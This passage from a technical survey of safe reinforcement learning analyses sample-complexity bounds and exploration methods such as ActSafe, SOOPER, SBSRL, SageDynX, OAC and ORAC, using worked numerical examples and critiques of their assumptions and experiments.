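where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs add up to at most 100. If the safest policy stays 10 below the limit, strict safety takes about 100 times as many samples. A margin of 1 makes it 10,000 times. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this increase in the hardest problems.

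Safety limits can also restrict how much useful data a learner collects. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) studies a learner that wants to estimate how much reward a given policy would earn. It may gather data with other policies, but its cumulative safety score must stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what a known default policy would have achieved. Suppose the default action scores 1 per episode and the action the learner needs to test scores 0. With $\alpha=0.05$, the learner can test that action in at most one episode out of 20.

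Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the obstacle can be more than a delay of this kind, because in some problems no safe learner can collect data efficiently, even one that already knows how noisy each reward is. This is true even of some simple problems whose states form a tree. Under a condition that rules such problems out, the paper's algorithm has an extra error, compared with an ideal safe learner, that shrinks like $n^{-3/2}$ in the number of samples $n$. The rate is $n^{-1}$ for simply running the policy being evaluated. With 100 times the data, the algorithm's extra error would fall by a factor of 1,000, rather than 100. The theorem concerns evaluating a fixed policy when the transitions are already known, so it does not directly settle how hard it is to search for the best policy. But a learner that explores safely also has to evaluate policies it has not yet run, usually without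 knowing the transitions.

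## Optimism with safety guarantees in continuous systems

DOPE and OptPess-LP rely on visit counts, so they do not work for robots and other continuous systems. The pessimistic test is also harder in these systems because, to certify even one policy, the learner has to find the highest cost that any function in the plausible set predicts for it.

Four algorithms offer guarantees for such systems: ActSafe, by As and colleagues; SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), by Wendl and colleagues; SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), by Vignola and colleagues; and SageDynX, which Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) present in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. SageDynX learns without ever resetting the system. All four rely on the Gaussian process theorem and its assumptions about the kernel and the bound $B$, and all need a safe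 starting point. They differ mainly in how they make the learner explore inside its certified safe set. Andreas Krause is an author of all four papers, and most of the other authors also work at ETH Zurich, so the papers do not independently confirm one another.

### Three ways to reach the edge of the safe set

In the vibration example from the previous section, speed 4 earns 1 and any other speed $v$ earns $v$, but the car has to measure at speed 4 before it can certify speed 5. Suppose the car also knows that its stopping distance never falls as speed rises. With $L=4.5$ and a measurement of 1.6 m at speed 2, the stopping distance at speed 3 must be between 1.6 and 6.1 m, a range of 4.5 m. At speed 4 the range is 9 m.

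The car could explore in any of these ways:

- *Explore first.* For a fixed number of episodes, it drives at the certified speed with the widest range. After that it drives at the certified speed with the highest reward.
- *Add a bonus.* It drives at the certified speed with the highest sum of reward and $\lambda$ times the range.
- *Impose a constraint.* It picks the highest reward among certified speeds whose range is at least some threshold. When no such speed remains, it stops exploring.

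| Rule | Speeds driven | Total reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Explore first, 3 episodes | 4, 5, 3, then always 5 | 6 |
| Bonus, $\lambda=0.40$ | always 3 | 2 per episode |
| Bonus, $\lambda=0.45$ | 4, then always 5 | 4 |
| Bonus, $\lambda=0.50$ | 4, 5, 3, then always 5 | 6 |
| Constraint, threshold 1 m | 3, 4, then always 5 | 6 |
| Constraint, threshold 5 m | 4, then always 5 | 4 |
| Constraint, threshold 10 m | always 3 | 2 per episode |

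Every rule has a setting that can be chosen badly. A small change in $\lambda$ is enough to turn the best result into a permanent loss, because the bonus has to convert metres of uncertainty into reward. The threshold is easier to choose because it is in metres and can be derived from the accuracy the task needs. Exploring first uses a run at speed 3 after the car has already tried speed 5, although no measurement at speed 3 could make it the better choice.

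### ActSafe: information first, reward later

ActSafe explores first. During its exploration phase it ignores reward and solves

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\;\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal{M}_n}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\|\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the certified safe set and $\mathcal{M}_n$ the set of plausible models. This is close to OPAX, with the search restricted to certified policies. Safety doesn't depend on the optimistic choice of model, since membership of $\mathcal{S}_n$ already rests on the worst plausible cost.

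The objective also addresses covariate shift. Because the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal{M}_n$, the predicted uncertainty of the selected plan is at least as large as the uncertainty any certified policy would encounter in the real system. Once that prediction is small, the model must be accurate along the trajectories of every certified policy. The learner can then switch to the certified policy with the highest reward, without having needed to know in advance which one it was.

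The safe set grows through a measure of distance between policies. A new policy $\pi$ joins if some certified policy $\pi'$ satisfies $P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$, where $P_n(\pi')$ is the worst plausible cost of $\pi'$, and $D$ bounds how much the cost can rise if the learner follows $\pi$ instead. For small changes,

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(L_c+\frac{T C_{\max}L_f}{\sigma}\Big)\|\pi(s_t)-\pi'(s_t)\|\Big].$$

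$L_c$ and $L_f$ bound how sharply the cost and the dynamics change with the action, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose there are 50 steps, $L_c$, $L_f$ and $C_{\max}$ all equal 1, and $\sigma=0.1$. If $\pi'$ leaves 5 units of budget unused, a new policy may differ from it by at most 0.0002 in each action, so the formal safe set grows in very small increments.

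As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode keeps its expected cost within the budget. Their reward guarantee covers only the policy chosen after exploration. That policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that $H$ such expansions could reach, provided the exploration phase lasts $n^*$ episodes with

$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\text{const}\cdot\frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

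Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 64. This formula is impractical for deciding when to stop exploring, and in the experiments the researchers set the length of the exploration phase by hand.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, a version of ActSafe with Gaussian processes explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. OPAX and a variant of ActSafe that planned with the mean model alone both broke the safety limits. In the pendulum task, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the state space well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the safety boundary. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than the other methods, as the theory predicts, because of its pessimism.

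For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks that predict a compressed version of the image. The plausible set then contains only the networks in the ensemble. The planner handles the worst-case cost with an uncertainty penalty and an approximate solver. In the second phase it is optimistic about reward, whereas the theorem covers a policy chosen pessimistically. In place of the safe starting point, all methods in the comparison get a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which they may collect data without regard for safety. The warm-up is less than 5% of the data and imitates a supervised period before deployment, but a robot without such a period would be unprotected at the start.

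In Safety Gym, a benchmark where simulated robots navigate past hazards, ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than the other methods across ten runs per task. LAMBDA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, earned slightly more reward but was much less safe. In three versions the researchers built with rewards only at the goal, ActSafe did far better than a greedy learner and broke the limit once. On a sparse-reward version of the cart-pole, greedy and random exploration both failed to find a useful policy. A learner that added an uncertainty bonus to its reward found one, but ActSafe's was better. These tests are good evidence for seeking uncertainty when rewards are rare, but weaker evidence for the safety theorem, because the image-based version of ActSafe satisfies few of the theorem's assumptions.

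### SOOPER: switching to a safe policy in time

SOOPER takes a different approach to certification. It doesn't require the learned policy $\pi_n$ to be safe from start to finish. Instead it watches the cost during each episode and hands control to the safe policy prior $\hat\pi$ before the budget runs out. At every step, $\pi_n$ proposes an action $a_t$, and the system executes it only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}}\;+\;\gamma^t\,\underbrace{\bar Q_n(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic future cost}}\;<\;d.$$

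$\bar Q_n(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ in $s_t$ and then following $\hat\pi$. If the test fails, the agent follows $\hat\pi$ for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and, for simplicity, later costs are not discounted. The car has incurred a cost of 6, and taking the proposed action and then following the prior would add at most 3 in expectation. The total is 9, so the car takes the action. At the next step, the cost so far is 7 and the next proposal could add 3.5, which makes 10.5, so the prior takes over. The switch is still in time because the earlier test ensured that enough budget remained for the prior to finish the episode. Wendl and colleagues' safety proof applies this argument at every step. The learner can therefore enter states that the prior would avoid, as long as the prior can get it out again at an acceptable cost.

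Computing the worst plausible future cost exactly is intractable, so SOOPER uses the mean model and adds a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{pess}}\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|$ to the cost of every step. The theorem requires

$$\lambda_{\text{pess}}=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest step cost and the kernel's maximum. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state coordinates, a noise level of 0.1 and $\beta_N=7.4$, the multiplier is about 22,000. An error bar of 0.001 would then add 22 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. A learner with that multiplier would hardly ever leave its prior until its model was extremely accurate.

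The learner trains $\pi_n$ in simulated episodes that end wherever the switch to the prior would occur. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that state. If the prior would earn 20 and a safe route that avoids the switch would earn 35, the learner does better by finding that route. Earlier methods also ended episodes at an intervention but treated the final reward as a setting to tune. With SOOPER's pessimistic estimate, a policy's reward in the version with early endings is never higher than what the real system would yield under the same dynamics.

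This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, which standard reinforcement learning can handle:

$$\pi_n\in\arg\max_\pi\;\big\{J_{\tilde r}(\pi,\mu_n)+\lambda_{\text{bonus}}\,J_{\sigma_n}(\pi,\mu_n)\big\}.$$

Here $J_{\tilde r}$ is the expected discounted reward in the mean model, with the early endings included. $J_{\sigma_n}$ is the expected discounted sum of the error bars along the trajectory, and the weight $\lambda_{\text{bonus}}$ is the sum of a term for exploration and a term for enlarging the safe set. The learner explores where the error bars are wide because a policy might get more reward there than the mean model predicts, and because collecting data there narrows the error bars. Narrower error bars lower the pessimistic cost, which delays the switch and so enlarges the safe set. The same data serves both purposes, so one bonus is enough, and the learner pursues reward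 from the first episode instead of waiting for an exploration phase to end.

### What SOOPER's regret bound requires

With probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER stays within its budget in every episode, and its cumulative regret satisfies

$$R(N)\le O\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Gamma_{N\log N}$ is the information gain from about $N\log N$ observations. The proof divides the regret of an episode into the reward that the best policy would lose if it had to run with the switch, and the regret of an unconstrained learner in the problem with early endings. The optimistic argument from earlier in the report handles the unconstrained part.

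Covariate shift causes the difficulty in the other part. The best policy may propose an action that the test rejects only because the model is uncertain about it. The system then executes the prior's action, so the learner gets no data on the one it rejected. To bound the uncertainty there, Wendl and colleagues compare the two policies' action probabilities. They assume that the prior chooses its actions at random from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, cut off at the edges of the action range. Every permitted action then has some chance of occurring under the prior, and the density ratio between the best policy and the prior is at most

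$$C=p_{\max}\,(2\pi\sigma_a^2)^{d_a/2}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{D_A^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\Big).$$

Here, $d_a$ is the number of action coordinates, $D_A$ is the width of the action range, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest density that the best policy gives to any action. For one action coordinate between −1 and 1 and $p_{\max}=1$, the ratio is at most about 19 if $\sigma_a=1$, 3,700 if $\sigma_a=0.5$, and $10^{86}$ if $\sigma_a=0.1$. A cautious policy usually has little randomness, so the bound is weakest for the priors one would trust most.

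The regret bound is sublinear only if the information gain grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. The squared-exponential kernel meets this condition because its information gain grows like a power of $\ln N$, but the power can be large. For a cart-pole, which has five inputs (four state coordinates and one action), the standard estimate is $(\ln N)^6$. Ignoring constants, the regret bound then falls below $N$ only after about $10^{99}$ episodes. For the rougher Matérn kernels, the usual estimate of information gain meets the condition only if the smoothness parameter exceeds three times the number of inputs. That threshold is 15 for the cart-pole, but the values commonly used are 1.5 and 2.5. The theorem proves that SOOPER eventually learns with suitable kernels, but it cannot explain why SOOPER learns quickly in tests.

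A further assumption is that, from every state, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's. For the braking car, a cautious driver who never goes fast must still brake at least as well as the best driver when starting at high speed. Wendl and colleagues state that if this assumption fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy it can reach safely with the given prior.

The proof also assumes that the best policy stays below the limit by a positive margin at every step, whatever has happened so far, which is stricter than requiring its expected cost to be below the budget. Suppose the budget is 3 and the best policy incurs zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 20 in the other. Its expected cost is only 2, but the switch would interrupt it in the costly episode, even with a perfect model. The regret bound therefore seems to apply only where the best policy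 rarely has such costly episodes. This strictness helps safety, because the switch responds to the cost that has actually occurred and so limits some of the damage that a budget on average cost alone would allow.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The deep-learning version estimates uncertainty from the spread of predictions across an ensemble of neural networks. It trains its policy on short simulated rollouts, as Janner and colleagues did. It also learns the reward and cost functions, and replaces exact maximisation with a fixed number of training updates. The safety theorem does not cover any of these substitutions, nor does it establish that the networks disagree where their predictions are wrong.

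Wendl and colleagues first trained priors under altered dynamics and then continued learning under the true ones. Their five tasks came from Safety Gym, a race-car simulator and RWRL, a benchmark that adds real-world difficulties to standard control tasks. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also intervenes with a backup policy, and with two common CMDP solvers that don't ensure safety during learning. All methods started from the same prior for each task. SOOPER's largest recorded cost stayed within the limit in every task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also stayed safe. Each cost estimate was an average over 128 episodes, so the result concerns expected cost, and individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

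Other tests changed the source of the prior. In one, the researchers trained a prior using only 2 million recorded steps from a Safety Gym navigation task. SOOPER then improved on it online, stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods. In another, SOOPER learned to swing up a cart-pole from three stacked 64 by 64 pixel greyscale images, using an image encoder that the researchers had pretrained under different dynamics. It came close to the best performance without breaking the limit.

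The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres despite delays in its motors and position measurements. The prior came from a simulator based on physical equations. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and satisfied the cost limit throughout. This is a demanding test of transfer from a simulator to a real machine, but we can't tell from one car on one course how often the method would fail elsewhere.

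Wendl and colleagues report that in ablation tests, which remove or change parts of the method, each component was key to good performance and safety. This supports the design, but it also means the scale of each component matters. Vignola and colleagues' main objection to bonuses is that a badly chosen weight leads to too much exploration of irrelevant regions or too little exploration overall.

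### SBSRL: many sampled models and an exploration constraint

SBSRL replaces both the uncertainty penalty and the exploration bonus. In each episode, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\;\text{ for } m=1,\dots,M,\qquad J_{\sigma_n}(\pi,\mu_n)\ge d_\sigma^n.$$

The functions $f_n^1,\dots,f_n^M$ are sampled models of the dynamics, and the policy must stay within a slightly tightened budget in all of them. $J_{\sigma_n}$ is the uncertainty that the policy would accumulate over an episode, and $d_\sigma^n$ is the minimum the learner accepts. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this minimum, the exploration constraint has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it, the problem has no solution, and the learner stops exploring and keeps the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

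A finite number of sampled models can suffice. The learner draws them from the Gaussian process before it has any data. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to lie within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics at every input. A policy that meets the tightened budget in that model also meets the original budget in reality. After each episode, the learner clips every model to the current error bars. For example, if a model predicts 12 m at some speed and the top of the error bar is 10 m, the learner lowers the prediction to 10 m. This brings the prediction closer to the true value if that value lies inside the error bar. The accurate model therefore stays accurate, although nobody knows which one it is.

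Since $\zeta$ limits the error at *every* input, the safety proof holds however far the new policy moves the input distribution. The required number of samples shows how much this costs:

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

Here $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. If that probability were 5%, with $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, a system with two state coordinates would need about 65,000 samples and one with four about 1.4 billion. Even 5% is generous, because the proof also requires

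$$\zeta<\frac{\sigma_w\Delta}{\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2C_{\max}},$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the noise level and $\Delta$ is the margin by which some initial policy meets the budget under every initial model. For 50 steps, four coordinates, a step cost of at most 1, a noise level of 0.1 and a margin of 5, $\zeta$ must be below 0.0001. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and observe that far fewer samples keep policies safe in practice.

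**The stopping rule.** SBSRL sets $d_\sigma^n$ in proportion to $\varepsilon/\beta_n$. When no certified policy can accumulate that much uncertainty, the model predicts the reward and cost of all of them accurately enough to choose among them. This gives the same protection against later covariate shift as ActSafe's exploration phase, but the learner discovers when it has finished. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, it is safe in every episode and stops by episode $\bar n$, the smallest integer for which

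$$\bar n\ge C\,\frac{\gamma_{\bar nT}^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The final policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the reachable part of the safe set, with a small margin to the limit. The constant $C$ depends on the episode length and other features of the problem. The information gain must grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of observations, which allows rougher kernels than SOOPER's bound does. However, SBSRL's guarantee covers the final policy and not the reward lost during learning.

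With Gaussian processes, SBSRL came close to the best performance on the pendulum and the cart-pole and stayed within the limit in every episode. A variant that imposed the limit only on the mean model violated it in both tasks. As and colleagues saw the same failure with their own mean-only variant, which makes this one of the more consistent findings in the area, although the two teams have ties to each other.

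SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe, whether ActSafe's exploration phase lasted three or five episodes. This fits the theory, because SBSRL could collect reward whenever a rewarding policy was also informative. In the first episode, the exploration constraint made little difference because the most rewarding policy was already informative enough. The advantage is encouraging, but five runs on one low-dimensional task are not enough to establish which approach is better in general.

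For larger systems, Vignola and colleagues use an ensemble of networks and require each network's cost estimate to meet the limit. The ensemble has far fewer networks than the theorem has samples, and nothing guarantees that one of them is close to the truth everywhere. The team tried this version on a 60 Hz race car. Because measurements are delayed, a single reading is not enough, so the model received the five latest states, 45 numbers in all. Training began with recorded drives of the real car. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle, so any limit above zero would allow some light contact. In three runs, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs.

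### SageDynX: one continuous run

ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL reset the system to a starting state after each episode, which isn't possible for a drone in flight. SageDynX learns from a single trajectory and keeps every state inside a permitted region at all times, which is stricter than a budget on expected cost. It assumes a small safe region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. Every plan must bring the system back to this region under every plausible model and any bounded noise. The system doesn't have to complete the return, because after collecting useful data it can make a new plan that still ends in the safe region.

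Exploration without resets faces an extra difficulty. The learner may plan a route to an uncertain state and then miss it, because its model of the route is wrong too. Prajapat and colleagues show that such a miss is also informative. If the real trajectory follows the plan, it reaches the uncertain state, and if it drifts away by more than noise can explain, the model must have been inaccurate at some point along the way. The learner only has to plan for an uncertainty $\epsilon_d$ somewhat larger than the uncertainty $\epsilon_c$ it wants to be sure of finding:

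$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w\,(\epsilon_c+\tilde\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H_c-1}(L+L_w)^k.$$

$L$ bounds how fast the system amplifies a deviation, $L_w$ bounds how fast the width of the error bars changes with the state, $\tilde\eta$ bounds the noise, and $H_c$ is the number of planned steps. In the proof, this inequality accounts for covariate shift, the difference between the inputs in the plan and those the system actually visits. Suppose $\epsilon_c=0.01$, $L_w=0.1$, and the plan covers 20 steps without noise. If $L=1$, the learner must aim for an uncertainty of 0.067. If $L=1.2$, it must aim for 0.64, which may be more than it can find anywhere. In that case, the guarantee allows much larger errors to remain.

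For a particular task, SageDynX can usually stop exploring before the uncertainty is at most $\epsilon_d$ in every reachable state, although Prajapat and colleagues prove that reaching that point takes finite time. The learner computes an optimistic plan, which earns the most reward under any plausible model, and a pessimistic plan, which is safe under every plausible model and has a guaranteed minimum reward. If the optimistic reward and this minimum differ by no more than a set tolerance, the pessimistic plan is good enough and exploration ends. Otherwise the learner takes another measurement, preferably near the optimistic route. A drone that has to fly low would therefore learn about the air near the ground and might never learn how air behaves at high altitude.

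With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints at all times, and after finitely many updates the learner's policy is nearly optimal among those it can reach safely. The performance guarantee covers only a finite planning horizon. It also assumes that the learner already knows the dynamics accurately inside the safe region and could steer between any two states there under every plausible model. Noise limits the achievable accuracy, and the bounds grow exponentially with the horizon when $L>1$.

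Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm would need. For the squared-exponential kernel, their upper bound grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}(\ln\frac1\varepsilon)^{2n_x}$ and the lower bound like $\varepsilon^{-2}(\ln\frac1\varepsilon)^{n_x/2}$, where $n_x$ is the number of state coordinates. The bounds match up to logarithmic factors, as they say, but with four coordinates and $\varepsilon=0.01$, those factors differ by a factor of about 9,500, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

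In simulation, a drone with six state coordinates had to trace a heart shape under aerodynamic disturbances, and a car with four had to follow a race track. One comparison method did no learning, and another explored for a fixed time (500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car) before pursuing the task. Over ten runs per task, SageDynX's cumulative regret was about a tenth of theirs. The result supports exploring only what the task needs. It is not a direct comparison with ActSafe, because the method that explored first resembles ActSafe but works without resets.

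In these tests, SageDynX followed its theory more closely than the ensemble-based methods did, because it used Gaussian processes throughout. It still checked safety on only a finite sample of models and searched only among simple feedback rules. Computing a sequence of commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, which is fast enough for many machines but about twice as long as the 17 milliseconds between commands at 60 Hz. The method has not been tested with camera images or on a robot with dozens of state coordinates.

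## Optimism without a dynamics model

The safety theorems for continuous systems rely on Gaussian processes, which work poorly with camera images or dense traffic. Some researchers therefore drop the dynamics model. Their learner estimates total future reward and cost directly from experience and uses those estimates to explore optimistically. These methods work with large neural networks and need no kernel, norm bound or safe policy prior, but the learner will sometimes exceed the safety limit while it learns.

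### Critics and stored experience

A *critic* is a network that estimates the total a policy will collect from some point on. The cost critic $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ estimates the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and a reward critic $Q_r^\pi$ does the same for reward. The learner keeps its past transitions in a *replay buffer* and trains the cost critic on random samples from it, towards the target

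$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_c^\pi(s',a'), \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

Here $c$ is the recorded cost and $s'$ is the recorded next state, but $a'$ is a new action from the policy being trained, called the *target policy*. The critic therefore learns partly from its own predictions, sometimes for actions never tried in $s'$.

Methods that reuse old records are *off-policy*. *On-policy* methods train only on fresh data from the current policy and usually need far more of it. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) argue in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that needing less data matters most where an agent must learn in the real world, as in mixed traffic. But they also point out that on-policy learning has a safety advantage, because the policy that collects the data is the one being trained to respect the limit. An off-policy learner can explore with a different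 policy, and the standard method does nothing to keep that policy within the limit.

### Shifting the exploration policy

Off-policy learners tend to overestimate reward, so Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method, trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) identifies two drawbacks of exploring with the policy trained on this lower estimate. If the estimate has a false peak, the policy can get stuck there. The policy also draws its actions from a bell curve, so it explores equally on both sides of the mean, even though earlier policies have probably already covered one side.

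Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), keeps the cautious target policy but explores with a second policy. It treats half the gap between the two critics as the error bar $\sigma_Q$ and forms an upper bound $Q^{\text{UB}} = \mu_Q + \beta\sigma_Q$ around their average $\mu_Q$. If the critics predict 10 and 6, the average is 8 and the error bar 2, so $\beta = 4$ gives an upper bound of 16. OAC then moves the mean action in the direction in which this bound rises:

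$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma_T\, g}{\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma_T\, g}}, \qquad g = \nabla_a Q^{\text{UB}}(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_T}.$$

$\mu_T$ and $\Sigma_T$ are the mean and covariance of the target policy, and $\delta$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and exploration policies. Suppose the braking car could choose any speed, and its target policy had a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. With $\delta = 2$, the exploration policy would have a mean of 3 m/s. The formula always makes the divergence equal to $\delta$, so uncertainty affects the direction of the shift but not its size.

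Ciosek and colleagues impose the limit $\delta$ to keep training stable and make disastrous actions less likely. On a simulated humanoid, OAC scored 5,033 against 4,586 for SAC, a clear gain of about 10%. It did somewhat better than SAC on the four-legged Ant and matched it on a walking robot, but its results on HalfCheetah varied too much to judge. When they replaced the upper bound with the lower bound but kept the shift, performance fell on the humanoid and changed little elsewhere, so optimism itself seems to have mattered mainly on the hardest task.

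### Where covariate shift comes in

The replay buffer holds data from the exploration policy and from old target policies, but the critic must be accurate on the states and actions that the current target policy visits. For a fixed target policy, this mismatch is covariate shift. When the target policy changes, the correct value of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ changes too, but the stored transitions remain valid because the next state, given the current state and action, doesn't depend on the policy.

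OAC limits this shift by keeping the two policies close. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction*, objected that this also prevents the learner from trying the most informative actions. They removed the limit and weighted each stored state and action by a density ratio:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi_T}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}, \qquad L_i=\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D} w(s,a)\,\big(Q_i(s,a)-y\big)^2.$$

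Here $d^{\pi_T}$ is the distribution of states and actions that the target policy visits, $d^{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution in the buffer, and $L_i$ is the training loss of critic $i$. The same weights were applied in training both policies.

Suppose 80% of the car's stored runs are at 2 m/s and 20% at 5 m/s, while the target policy drives at each speed half the time. The weights are then 0.625 and 2.5. If the critic's squared error is 0.1 at the lower speed and 2 at the higher one, the unweighted average is 0.48. The weighted average is 1.05, which is the critic's average error under the target policy.

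The learner has to estimate the ratio, since it knows neither distribution. Multiplying the ratios of action probabilities along a trajectory is unreliable: a ratio of 1.1 per step becomes about 14,000 after 100 steps. Li, Cheng and colleagues instead adapted a family of methods called DICE, for distribution correction estimation, which use a balance equation. With $p_0$ as the distribution of starting states,

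$$d^{\pi}(s',a')=\pi(a'\mid s')\Big[(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\Big].$$

Every visit to a state comes either from an episode that starts there or from a transition into it. Substituting $w\,d^{\mathcal D}$ for $d^\pi$ in the equation that expresses this balance leaves $w$ as the only unknown, and the learner can fit it using stored transitions.

DICE was designed for a fixed policy and a fixed, broad dataset. To stabilise it during learning, Li, Cheng and colleagues dropped the term for starting states, because early in training the target policy might choose starting actions unlike anything in the buffer. They also added regularisation, which biases the estimate, and flattened the weights by replacing each weight $w$ with $w^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a setting. With $\tau=2$, a weight 16 times as large as another becomes only 4 times as large. Their proof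 that weighting removes the bias from the policy update applies to the exact ratio and does not cover these modified weights.

The method still beat SAC and OAC on four of five simulated robots, with five runs on each, and matched OAC on the fifth, HalfCheetah. Without the weights, performance dropped substantially on three robots and somewhat on the other two. The learned weights also gave good estimates of the target policy's average reward, which is more direct evidence that they tracked the shift. However, adding the weights to ordinary OAC led to a large improvement on only one robot. This fits the researchers' argument that correction matters most when exploration moves far from the target policy. None of the tasks had a safety limit.

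Reweighting cannot make up for missing data. If the buffer contained no run at 5 m/s, computing the ratio there would require dividing by zero. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), which describes the same correction for safe learning, assumes this case does not occur. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the weight to zero there, which prevents extrapolation beyond the data. An action missing from the buffer may be the one whose cost is most important to learn for safety.

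Much of the field trains without such weights. The usual policy update in off-policy safe methods averages over stored states (*SGPC*, 2026). Another way to limit the shift is to favour recent data. *Policy as Data* (2026) finds that a short buffer reduces the shift but makes estimates noisier, while a long one can bias them towards older policies. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which uniform sampling gives the best long-run accuracy but sampling that favours recent data can get close to its own limit in fewer updates. Better ratio estimators continue to appear, but *Average-DICE* (2025) leaves using its estimator in policy-gradient algorithms to future work.

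### Optimism about both reward and cost

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) applies OAC's exploration to problems with a cost limit. It builds on Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%, instead of the average over all outcomes. This protects against rare disasters but can make the learner explore too little to find a good policy.

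Their method, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic), shifts the exploration policy towards actions with a high value of

$$Q_r^{\text{UB}}(s,a)-\bar\lambda\,Q_c^{\text{LB}}(s,a), \qquad \bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-(d-Q_c^{\text{LB}}(s,a))\big).$$

$Q_c^{\text{LB}}$ is a lower bound on the worst-case cost, and $\lambda$ is the learned multiplier on cost. ORAC therefore explores with a low estimate of cost, like the tabular algorithm OptCMDP. With $\lambda = 1$ and a cost limit of 10, a lower bound of 9.5 gives cost a weight of 0.5, and a lower bound of 9 or less gives it no weight.

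A small maze illustrates the benefit. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit of 5, so a learner that considers only the average takes it. A learner that limits cost in the worst 5% of episodes should take the long route. Over ten runs, WCSAC found the long route 60% of the time and ORAC 100%. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the figures were 30% and 80%.

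The gains were smaller in Safety-Gymnasium, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal (PointGoal1) or press the right button (PointButton1) without touching hazards. The limit of 10 applied to the average cost of the worst half or worst quarter of episodes.

| Task and share of worst episodes | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Worst-case cost, WCSAC | Worst-case cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
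| PointGoal1, half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1, half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointGoal1, quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

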